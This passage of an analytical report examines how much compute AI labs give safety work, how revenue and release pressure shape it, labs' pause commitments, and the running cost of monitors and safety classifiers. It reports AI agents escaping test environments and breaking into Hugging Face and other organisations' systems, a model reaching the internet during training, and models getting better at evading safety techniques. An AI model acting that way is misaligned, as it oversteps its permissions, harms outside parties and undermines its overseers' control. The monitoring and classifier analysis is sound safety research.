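Altman told the New Yorker that he felt out of step with much of traditional AI safety work, but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar disaster), an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Neither remark contradicts the 1 to 2% or includes another number. But they suggest that OpenAI's definition of safety work had changed considerably since the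 2023 announcement, so any safety share OpenAI published today might include little of the kind of work Superalignment did.

### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development during the week of 13 to 20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of the work that Anthropic counted. This category is broader than the one in OpenAI's 2023 promise, because many evaluations test what current models can do.

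Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute used by AI-led research. Mint, Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describe it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research and development. The second reading is more likely to be right, because three outlets agree on it and it explains why Anthropic would put the number beside the 6%, which also measures safety work.

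If AI-driven research is part of the total, the two percentages also put a limit on its size. Call its share of research compute $f$, and call safety's share of the remaining research compute $x$. Then

$$0.06 = 0.12f + x(1-f)$$

Since $x$ cannot be negative, $f$ cannot be more than 50%. If $f$ were 25%, $x$ would be 4%, so safety's share would be three times as high in AI-driven research as in the rest. Perhaps safety tasks are easier to hand over to AI, or safety teams have handed over more of them. The overall safety share could then rise without any decision to favour safety. If $f$ grew from 25% to 50% while the shares within each part stayed at 12% and 4%, the overall share would rise from 6% to 8%.

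That kind of growth is plausible. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. (The 26% measures work and is based on internal records such as Slack messages, so it cannot simply replace $f$, which measures compute.)

*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report by Ghaffary, described the 6 to 12% as computing resources for safety monitoring, and Scripps News described it similarly. But Anthropic reported its compute for safety under allocation and its monitoring of AI agents under a separate heading, oversight.

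Anthropic calls its estimates conservative, according to Business Today, and says that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some of the research depends more on people. The company chose the method and did the counting itself, so outsiders have to trust its figure until the independent evaluators it plans to bring in start monitoring such measurements. One reason to trust the figure is that 6% is unflattering for a company that presents itself as unusually careful, and Anthropic could have reported a higher share by defining safety more broadly.

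However, a single week is a small sample. Heavy testing before a model's release would raise the share, and a big training run would lower it. Anthropic also says it would expect the numbers to change if labs agreed to slow down, which is a reason to repeat the measurement. The company intends to publish such figures regularly.

### OpenAI's shift of 5 to 10%

In September 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted 5 to 10% of its compute towards safety. Chen is well placed to know. Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026) reports that Brockman told a Bloomberg podcast that month that dividing up compute was the hardest problem at OpenAI, and that he left decisions about research compute to "Mark or Jakob", meaning Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman also spoke of having "shifted a lot of compute", in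 remarks about misaligned models and slowing down that the newsletter thezvi reproduced.

A shift of 5 to 10% most naturally means that safety gained 5 to 10 percentage points, so a 2% share would have become 7 to 12%. It could also be a loose way of saying that safety's new total is 5 to 10%. The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2% does not give a starting point, because it describes a single team that had closed more than two years earlier, and OpenAI had other safety teams.

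The shift followed the summer's security incident and training pause, so some of the moved compute may have gone to tighter security and monitoring instead of research. The separate 20% figure that OpenAI gave in August is the extra compute needed to monitor a model, not a fifth of the company's chips, budget or researchers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*; Xataka, *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*).

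OpenAI's new structure will make future figures for its safety compute harder to interpret. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that the company was merging safety and research under one vice-president. Outsiders can ask how much compute a separate safety department uses, but in a merged organisation somebody has to classify each project as safety or other research, and some work, such as RLHF, is both.

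### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table sets out what each percentage measures.

| Lab and period | Figure | What it counts | What it is a percentage of | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, promise of July 2023 | 20% | Superintelligence alignment over four years; from 2024, AI safety in general | Compute secured by July 2023 | OpenAI's announcement and its letter to senators |
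| OpenAI, July 2023 to May 2024 | Nowhere near 20% | Compute that the Superalignment team received | Compute secured by July 2023 | Unnamed sources, in Kahn |
| OpenAI, same team, reported April 2026 | 1–2% | Compute that the team received, on the oldest hardware | OpenAI's compute, with the date and unit unclear | The New Yorker, in Tech Brew |
| Anthropic, 13–20 July 2026 | About 6% | Safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations | Compute for AI research and development | Anthropic's own estimate, in Mint |
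| Anthropic, same week | About 12% | Safety work within AI-driven research | Compute for AI-driven research and development | Anthropic's own estimate, in Mint |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 5–10% | Compute shifted towards safety, as an addition or a new total | OpenAI's compute, all of it or only the research part | Chen, speaking to MIT Technology Review |

OpenAI's figures of 20%, 2% and 10% cover different things. The 20% was for a whole field of research, the 2% was for one team, and the 10% may include security work that has little to do with either. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI's share for safety fell and then partly recovered, or that it has now overtaken Anthropic's.

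The two most recent figures do not show which lab gives safety a larger share of its compute, even when converted to the same total. If each lab uses half of its compute for research and development, roughly what Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, Anthropic's 6% is 3% of its total compute. On the same assumption, OpenAI's share is between 2.5% and 5% if Chen meant a new total and was speaking of research compute. It is between 6% and 11% if Chen meant an addition and was speaking of all compute, and safety already had 1%. OpenAI's share could therefore be slightly below Anthropic's or nearly four times as high, depending on what Chen meant.

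The assumption about research could also be wrong. If Anthropic uses 70% of its compute for research and development, its 6% is 4.2% of its total compute.

The same percentage also means different amounts of compute at different labs. OpenAI told investors in its memo that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much electrical capacity as OpenAI at the end of 2025, so 3% of OpenAI's capacity equaled about 4% of Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at that time, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

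Google and Meta would find it especially hard to produce a figure because they also use AI chips for search, advertising and other products. If Google reported safety compute as a share of all its AI compute, the figure would look very small beside Anthropic's, even if Google DeepMind devoted the same share of its research to safety. Anthropic has said that other labs could publish measurements like its own, but concedes that there is no standard method. It would be most useful to standardise the denominator, which is the total compute that safety compute is measured against. Labs will probably keep disagreeing about what counts as safety, but readers can allow for that if each lab lists the kinds of work it included.

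### Whether safety research needs a large share

A low share of compute does not necessarily mean that a lab neglects safety. According to Infobae, Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models. A researcher looking for ways to trick a finished model into misbehaving may only need to run it a few thousand times, and one working out what a safety test should measure may need no chips for weeks. If capability research consists largely of very large training runs, safety will have a small share of compute even at a lab with many safety researchers.

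Researchers who could not get chips have a strong argument that their experiments needed a lot of computing power, because OpenAI could have granted small requests without much loss. Instead, managers kept refusing the team's requests, and it had to give up its more ambitious ideas. In December 2023, the team did finish a project that used a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Such experiments need more computing power as the stronger model gets larger, and they are most informative when that model is close to the best available.

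Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives the general argument that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, while compute without researchers has nothing worth running. The article uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

If Greenblatt's formula for progress in AI software also held for safety research, a team that received 2% of a lab's compute instead of 20%, with the same staff, would make about 35% as much progress, because a tenth of the compute gives $0.1^{0.45} \approx 0.35$. Nobody has shown that safety research follows this formula. If it depended more on people, with exponents of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute, the team would make about 63% as much progress. Experiments that need little compute soften the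 effect of a shortage, but a tenfold cut would slow the team under either assumption.

The formula can also test how much of safety's low share of compute could be explained by safety experiments needing less of it. When the exponents add up to 1, a lab gets the most progress for its money if the fraction of a project's budget spent on compute equals the exponent on compute. That fraction is 45% for capability research. If it is 20% for safety research, a lab that spent the same amount on each would use 20 units of compute on safety for every 45 on capability, giving safety about 31% of the total. For safety's share to fall to Anthropic's 6% with equal budgets, compute would have to make up less than 3% of the cost of safety research. Some kinds of safety work may use that little compute, but training experiments and interpretability on large models do not. Most of the gap must therefore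 come from labs spending less on safety overall, as the race models predict for competing companies. This calculation does not show how much labs ought to spend on safety.

Low use can also result from earlier scarcity. Researchers who expect a refusal will design small experiments and stop asking for large ones. After a year or two, the safety team's needs would look modest in the lab's records, and managers could cite those records when they set the next budget. To find out how much compute its safety researchers could use, a lab would have to ask them to plan for, say, five times their current allocation and then judge the plans.

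The researchers' case also lacks a comparison, because Kahn's sources described how often managers refused the Superalignment team's requests but not how often they refused other teams'. Compute was scarce throughout the industry, and a team working on the next version of ChatGPT may also have had requests turned down. However, no other team is known to have been publicly promised a fifth of the company's compute and then refused extra chips while far below that level. To find out whether labs generally treat safety teams worse, an auditor would need the chip-hours each team requested and received each quarter. Labs that set budgets the way OpenAI did in 2024 should already have most of those records.

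## How revenue and release schedules affect safety work inside labs

The managers who divide up a lab's chips and staff know that the next model will bring in money, while the benefits of a safety project are much harder to predict. Anthropic described this problem in its 2026 prospectus, a document that US law requires companies to publish before selling shares to the public and that describes the business and the risks to investors. Companies have a legal incentive to list every possible risk, so a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of how likely the event is. But investors can also sue over misleading statements, so what Anthropic wrote about its sources of revenue is better evidence than most of what labs publish about themselves.

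### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), a Reuters report from September, describes a draft of Anthropic's IPO prospectus. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that a lab must release models in a "continuous and overlapping cadence" to stay at the frontier. It called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and their returns unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It did not disclose how much it spent on safety research.

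Anthropic also has large costs that would not fall if it lost customers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company earns most of its revenue from usage, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and it warned that slower growth than expected could strain its finances. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, put its cloud contracts at about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years and reported that it cannot cancel most of them. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Even at the pace of the final three months, about $67 billion a year, the contracts could take most of its revenue.

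Revenue also seems to follow the quality of the latest model. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to unpopular Claude models and competition from OpenAI's Astra, while others blamed the season. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter was 11%, so if all its costs had been fixed, an 11% drop in revenue would have wiped out its adjusted operating profit.

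At the end of June, Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, far more than any safety team could spend. But chips and experienced engineers are scarce, and a safety project has to compete with the next release for them.

A busy release schedule leaves a lab less time to test each model, but testing less to save time could cost the lab money later. Anthropic warned investors that it might discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reported. It also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

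Using AI for safety research could save some of that time, but it makes the research depend on the systems it is meant to check. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

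### How much power investors have

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public version of the prospectus, describes a single special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

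Investors still have other kinds of influence. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money for chips and harder to attract staff who expect to be paid partly in shares. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* pointed out in June 2026 that if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot first, analysts might judge Anthropic slow and too safe even if it had made the right decision.

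SAN also reported that Anthropic was spending almost all its revenue on research and development, and that its leaders expected the proportion to fall to 65% in the coming years. That budget includes safety research. If safety research kept the same share of the budget, it would have more money once revenue had grown by more than 54% (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54). Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly that much in one quarter that observers considered disappointing, so a fall to 65% would not by itself threaten safety research, but a long period of slow growth would be more dangerous.

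Anthropic also wrote in the draft that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI. Returns on safety spending could still be uncertain, since customers might pay for a model that behaves well without paying for research that could take a decade to become useful. thezvi read the public version more harshly, saying that Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and made clear that it would not slow frontier development on its own.

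### OpenAI's shift towards ChatGPT

OpenAI has been under similar pressure. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that the company had shifted resources from long-term research to the language models behind ChatGPT (*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, carried by The Irish Times in February 2026). Altman had declared a "code red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said that those who did not work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas.

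Most of the work that lost out to ChatGPT was not safety research. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because executives thought their projects mattered less to ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January after the leadership refused him more computing power and staff. He wanted to do capability research on continuous learning, which would let a model keep learning after its initial training. People familiar with the dispute said that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach, so ChatGPT may not have been the only reason for the refusal.

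The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI after suggesting that it was moving away from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. His concern was about research on AI's economic effects rather than on making models behave as intended, but the same commercial incentive could discourage a safety team from publishing embarrassing results.

Only Andrea Vallone's case clearly concerns safety. Vallone led research on model policy, or how a model should respond in sensitive situations, and left to join Anthropic. Two people familiar with the departure said OpenAI had given Vallone an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. They did not say that OpenAI had refused Vallone chips or staff. The mission may have been difficult because the qualities that make users attached to a chatbot also keep them coming back, a problem that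 more computing power would not fix.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' description and said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment. Chen and the employees may both be right, because research on future language models is long-term work and could take most of the compute while researchers with other ideas get very little. The Financial Times investigation is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT took resources from safety research in particular, but better evidence of how OpenAI allocates resources. Executives judged requests by how much they would help the main product, and a similar request system had left the Superalignment team short of chips in 2024.

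### Reorganised teams and faster testing

OpenAI also merged safety and research under one vice-president in July 2026, when its head of safety left, Stan reported. A merger can help safety researchers, because they see new models earlier and can influence how colleagues train them. It can also remove a senior manager whose only job is to argue for safety when a release date approaches. Several of Kahn's sources thought the Superalignment team's shortage got worse after it lost Ilya Sutskever's influence, which is some reason to worry about the change. But there are no figures for staff or compute before and after the merger, and the reorganisation alone doesn't show that either was cut.

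Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had greatly sped up its vetting of new models over the past few years as competition grew. Before that summer's security incident, the company often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees struggled to keep up. Better tools can shorten testing without making it worse, but if staff cannot keep up with the results, they will probably miss some warnings.

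In July, an OpenAI agent built from two models was taking a cybersecurity exam. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, it used a previously unknown bug to escape its test environment, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers. Hugging Face had detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its agent was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had been running tests, including this one, faster than its staff could fully supervise, though nobody has shown that a slower schedule would have prevented the break-in.

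### Weaker promises to pause

A safety framework could protect safety work from this kind of pressure. If a company decides in advance which results would make it stop, managers don't have to decide in the week before a launch. This works only if the company follows its rules even when they become expensive.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before any of its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without keeping this promise in full. Evaluators had found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

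Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It also told Obsolete that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. That answers part of the complaint, but the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which the current policy did not include. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, but its main list of revisions did not explicitly mention it, and few outsiders had noticed. The immediate danger was probably small, since Anthropic said it had ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protection, but the company had still revised a rule before it became inconvenient.

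In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again and dropped its commitment to hold back training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also argued that one company may be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the old commitment with more disclosure, including regular reports on the risks its models pose.

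The argument about pace is the same as the one in race models, but it fits badly with Anthropic's other main argument, that rivals copy good behaviour. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and says its effects are very strong. If that is right, a public promise to pause would have been worth keeping partly because other labs might have matched it. If rivals would have ignored the promise, they might ignore many of Anthropic's other good practices too. Perhaps labs copy only cheap practices, in which case the Race to the Top works least well for the most expensive safety measures.

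### Pauses and delays from August to November 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, both companies slowed some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it ran smaller ones to see how the model behaved. OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that Astra, then in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level, and left much of the work on the model suspended until it could move that work to more secure systems.

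OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. They could have delayed safety research as well, because the company had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, which many safety experiments need to do. OpenAI therefore prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved projects to secure systems. This helps safety teams while chips are idle and every team is waiting, but only until the move is complete.

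OpenAI again held back a model on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that the model had done badly in safety evaluations and that Altman had signalled OpenAI would not go ahead with its own share sale amid the growing safety risks.

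Anthropic announced its changes on 30 November, in Amodei's essay. It delayed the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

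Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are roughly 2% of the company. They are equal to more than a quarter of the full-time safety staff at four labs, which Glass.ai put at 373 in a disputed estimate. Moving an engineer from capability work to safety also slows capability work. But some of these people will do security work, which makes a lab safer but doesn't show researchers how to align a model. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was building restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

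When a newly trained model advances its capabilities, Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using the model to help develop more powerful successors. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, the wait gives researchers time to examine the model first. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has proposed that the law initially require the industry to wait 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long.

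Amodei defended the six-week delay as substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Its cost depends on whether it also delays the model's release. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would have raised sales by 20%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.6 billion in sales, a little over 1% of the cash and investments the company held in June. Losing customers permanently to a rival would cost more. During the delay, Anthropic can still use the chips set aside for pre-training to serve customers or run the smaller research projects that are continuing.

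As another part of Anthropic's plan, Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes what the labs have done but finds that it falls short of full employee-like access because the labs have intellectual property to protect. Competition can therefore limit safety work even at a company that has agreed to it, since the details evaluators most need to see may also be the most valuable to rivals.

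### Releases that continued

Both companies kept releasing models. Anthropic launched a new version of Claude Opus in September, ten days after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. On 9 November it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with improvements in coding, reasoning and image understanding. Three weeks later it announced the training delay.

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Slowed or held back | Released |
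|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks; its largest planned run, with no end date | |
| Late September | Anthropic | | New version of Claude Opus |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 9 November | Anthropic | | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Next pre-training run, for at least six weeks; general release of some advanced models | |

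Sambad English reported that in November Anthropic postponed some models that had not met its standards and limited the internal use of one model during testing. Customers could still use the models released earlier that month. Headlines made these changes sound broader than they were. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

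OpenAI's slowdown in August also seems to have delayed Astra by weeks rather than months. OpenAI suspended much of the work on the model in mid-August, yet thezvi names Astra as one of the reasons Anthropic struggled in the third quarter, which ended on 30 September. OpenAI did tighten its security and monitoring during the slowdown, but it gave up little because it could still release a competitive model in the same quarter.

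### Incidents or market rewards

Labs might do more safety work only after something goes wrong, or they might do it because customers and investors reward it. The timing of events in 2026 supports the first explanation. Before July, OpenAI was concentrating on ChatGPT and speeding up its tests, while Anthropic was weakening its promise to pause. Most moves toward more safety work came after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again".

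Incidents are only part of the explanation. OpenAI's safety framework had set the threshold for hacking ability before GPT-6.1 Astra approached it, and the company held the model back because of evaluations, not an attack. Altman described the August measures as a plan that OpenAI had always had, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. It is hard to know whether the company would have followed its framework so strictly without an embarrassing break-in a few weeks earlier. A lab that crossed a threshold in a year without such incidents would be a better test.

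Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's training delay. His statement rules out a single hidden accident as the cause, but earlier incidents may still have contributed. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during evaluations. More than 1,000 technology workers then signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, which The Straits Times attributed to the incidents at both companies. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the events of the previous few months had changed his mind about the need to slow down, and he listed the sudden speed of AI progress as his first concern.

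The best evidence for market rewards comes from hiring. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become much more interested in it. He says a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media. He gives no figures, and he has an interest in believing that Anthropic improves its rivals. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. The concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra also came from researchers.

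Customers also have reasons to care about safety. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes warned that failures by AI agents could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and a loss of trust among business customers. According to the Los Angeles Times, two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. They could leave quickly if Claude damaged their systems or if a rival's model wrote better code.

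A lab can lose business by keeping to its own rules. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. The dispute was about how a customer could use Claude, not about safety research.

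The share sale is limited evidence of investors' views on safety. They bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares on 19 November after reading more than 90 pages of risks, so they were at least willing to tolerate the company's concerns about safety. But Anthropic announced the training delay eleven days later, after it had their money, and they lacked the votes to prevent it.

Incidents therefore explain the timing of the changes better than market rewards do, but market rewards help explain which work grew. Businesses want AI agents that stay within their permissions and suppliers that protect their data, and both labs put much of their extra effort into security and monitoring. Hardly any customer will choose between Claude and ChatGPT because of basic research on how to control systems far more capable than today's. That research depends more on what a lab's leaders and staff believe. OpenAI's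 Superalignment team, which worked on this problem, lasted less than a year.

Amodei does not seem to think market rewards are enough. In his November essay, he asks for laws that would let regulators block training and releases, and thezvi quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic has said it will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January. If it extended the delay without a new incident while a rival released a stronger model, that would be much better evidence of voluntary restraint than anything either company did in 2026.

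## What safeguards cost to run

A safeguard that checks a model's work uses compute every time somebody uses the model, whereas a delayed training run costs a lab money once. Even if researchers show that a method catches dangerous requests, it protects nobody until a company pays to run it on all its traffic. Running cost therefore influences which research results companies adopt and what safety researchers choose to study.

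*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to stop Anthropic's models from helping people make weapons. The researchers also wanted it to be cheap to run, start answering quickly and seldom refuse harmless requests. Their prototype held up well against more than 3,000 hours of paid attempts to get round it, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. That made it impractical as a product, so the researchers had to find a version that refused less.

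### OpenAI's 20%

On 18 August 2026, after a pause in training during which it expanded its monitoring, OpenAI put the overhead of this monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. For Astra, it covers all inference with tools. OpenAI said the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads but gave no range.

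If monitoring adds 20% overhead, a lab needs 120 chips to do the work that 100 could do without it. A lab that cannot get more chips does 17% less of that work, so it bears the safety tax as slower development.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. Monitoring would add 2% to the total if the monitored inference made up a tenth of it, and 10% if it made up half. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to update the model after each batch of attempts, which is not inference, so the overhead on a whole training run is lower than 20%.

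An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflected internal research and that the company would not pass it on to customers. Training runs and evaluations have no customers to bill, so this concession is smaller than it sounds. The compute still has to be taken from other work, probably other research. OpenAI made the statement before it released Astra, which leaves open who pays for monitoring when customers use that model with tools.

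OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a written safety policy and judges whether content breaks it. In some product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. If that total includes the reasoning itself, the overhead was 16/84, or 19%, of the compute used for other work. The similarity to 20% is probably a coincidence, since the 16% is the top of a range and describes a different system. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns the real risks, so the overhead may fall after the first weeks.

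By the end of October 2026, the expanded monitoring also covered OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI replayed the records of the agents' break-in at Hugging Face through the new system, which raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the breach. The test was favourable because OpenAI built the system after it knew what had happened. Better evidence comes from a live case in September, when a model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

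### How staged checks save compute

OpenAI's cheap detectors and costlier investigators make up a staged system. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give a formula for the cost of such a system:

$$\text{overhead} = c_1 + p \times c_2$$

Here $c_1$ is the compute used by the first, lighter check and $c_2$ is the compute used by the second, heavier one, both as percentages of the compute used for the work they check. $p$ is the fraction of cases that go on to the second check.

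OpenAI has not published these values, but invented ones show how a system could arrive at 20%. Suppose the cheap check costs 1%, it passes on 9.5% of cases, and the expensive check costs 200%:

$$1\% + 0.095 \times 200\% = 20\%$$

An investigator can cost more than the work it investigates if it reads the whole record several times or reasons about it at length. Investigating everything would cost twice as much as the work itself, and ten times as much as the staged system.

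In this example, 19 of the 20 percentage points of overhead come from investigations, nearly all of them of harmless sessions. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 equally long sessions are harmful, and the cheap check flags 95 of those and 9,405 harmless ones. If researchers halve the false alarms without missing any more harmful sessions, $p$ falls to 4.8% and the overhead to 10.6%. Even if the improved check costs twice as much to run, the overhead is only 11.6%.

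A lab can also save compute by making the low-compute check less sensitive, but the check will then miss more harmful sessions. Research that reduces false alarms is valuable partly because it removes the temptation to save money this way.

Staging also helps customers. When a safeguard has only one check, each false alarm means a harmless question is refused. In a staged system, a false alarm from the inexpensive first check uses some extra compute, but the customer usually still gets an answer. Developers can therefore make the first check more sensitive than they could if it were the only one.

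### Anthropic's classifiers, from 24% to about 1%

Sharma and colleagues made their system practical by retraining it to flag text less readily and by building it from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the prototype. One classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the guarded model blocked 95% of attempts to get forbidden information, compared with 14% for the unguarded one.

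Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. The *Constitutional Classifiers* web page describes this increase as not statistically significant.

A 23.7% increase in the cost of running models can use up most of a thin profit margin. If a lab had an 11% operating margin, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, and running models for customers made up half its costs, the increase would use up about 10.5 of those 11 percentage points.

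In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the system's two classifiers with one that read the request and the answer together. This gave better protection in testing but used 50% more compute than their version of the earlier design. They then looked for ways to use less compute while keeping the protection. The table shows each step. A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the dangerous test questions.

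| System | Compute cost (earlier design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious failures found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
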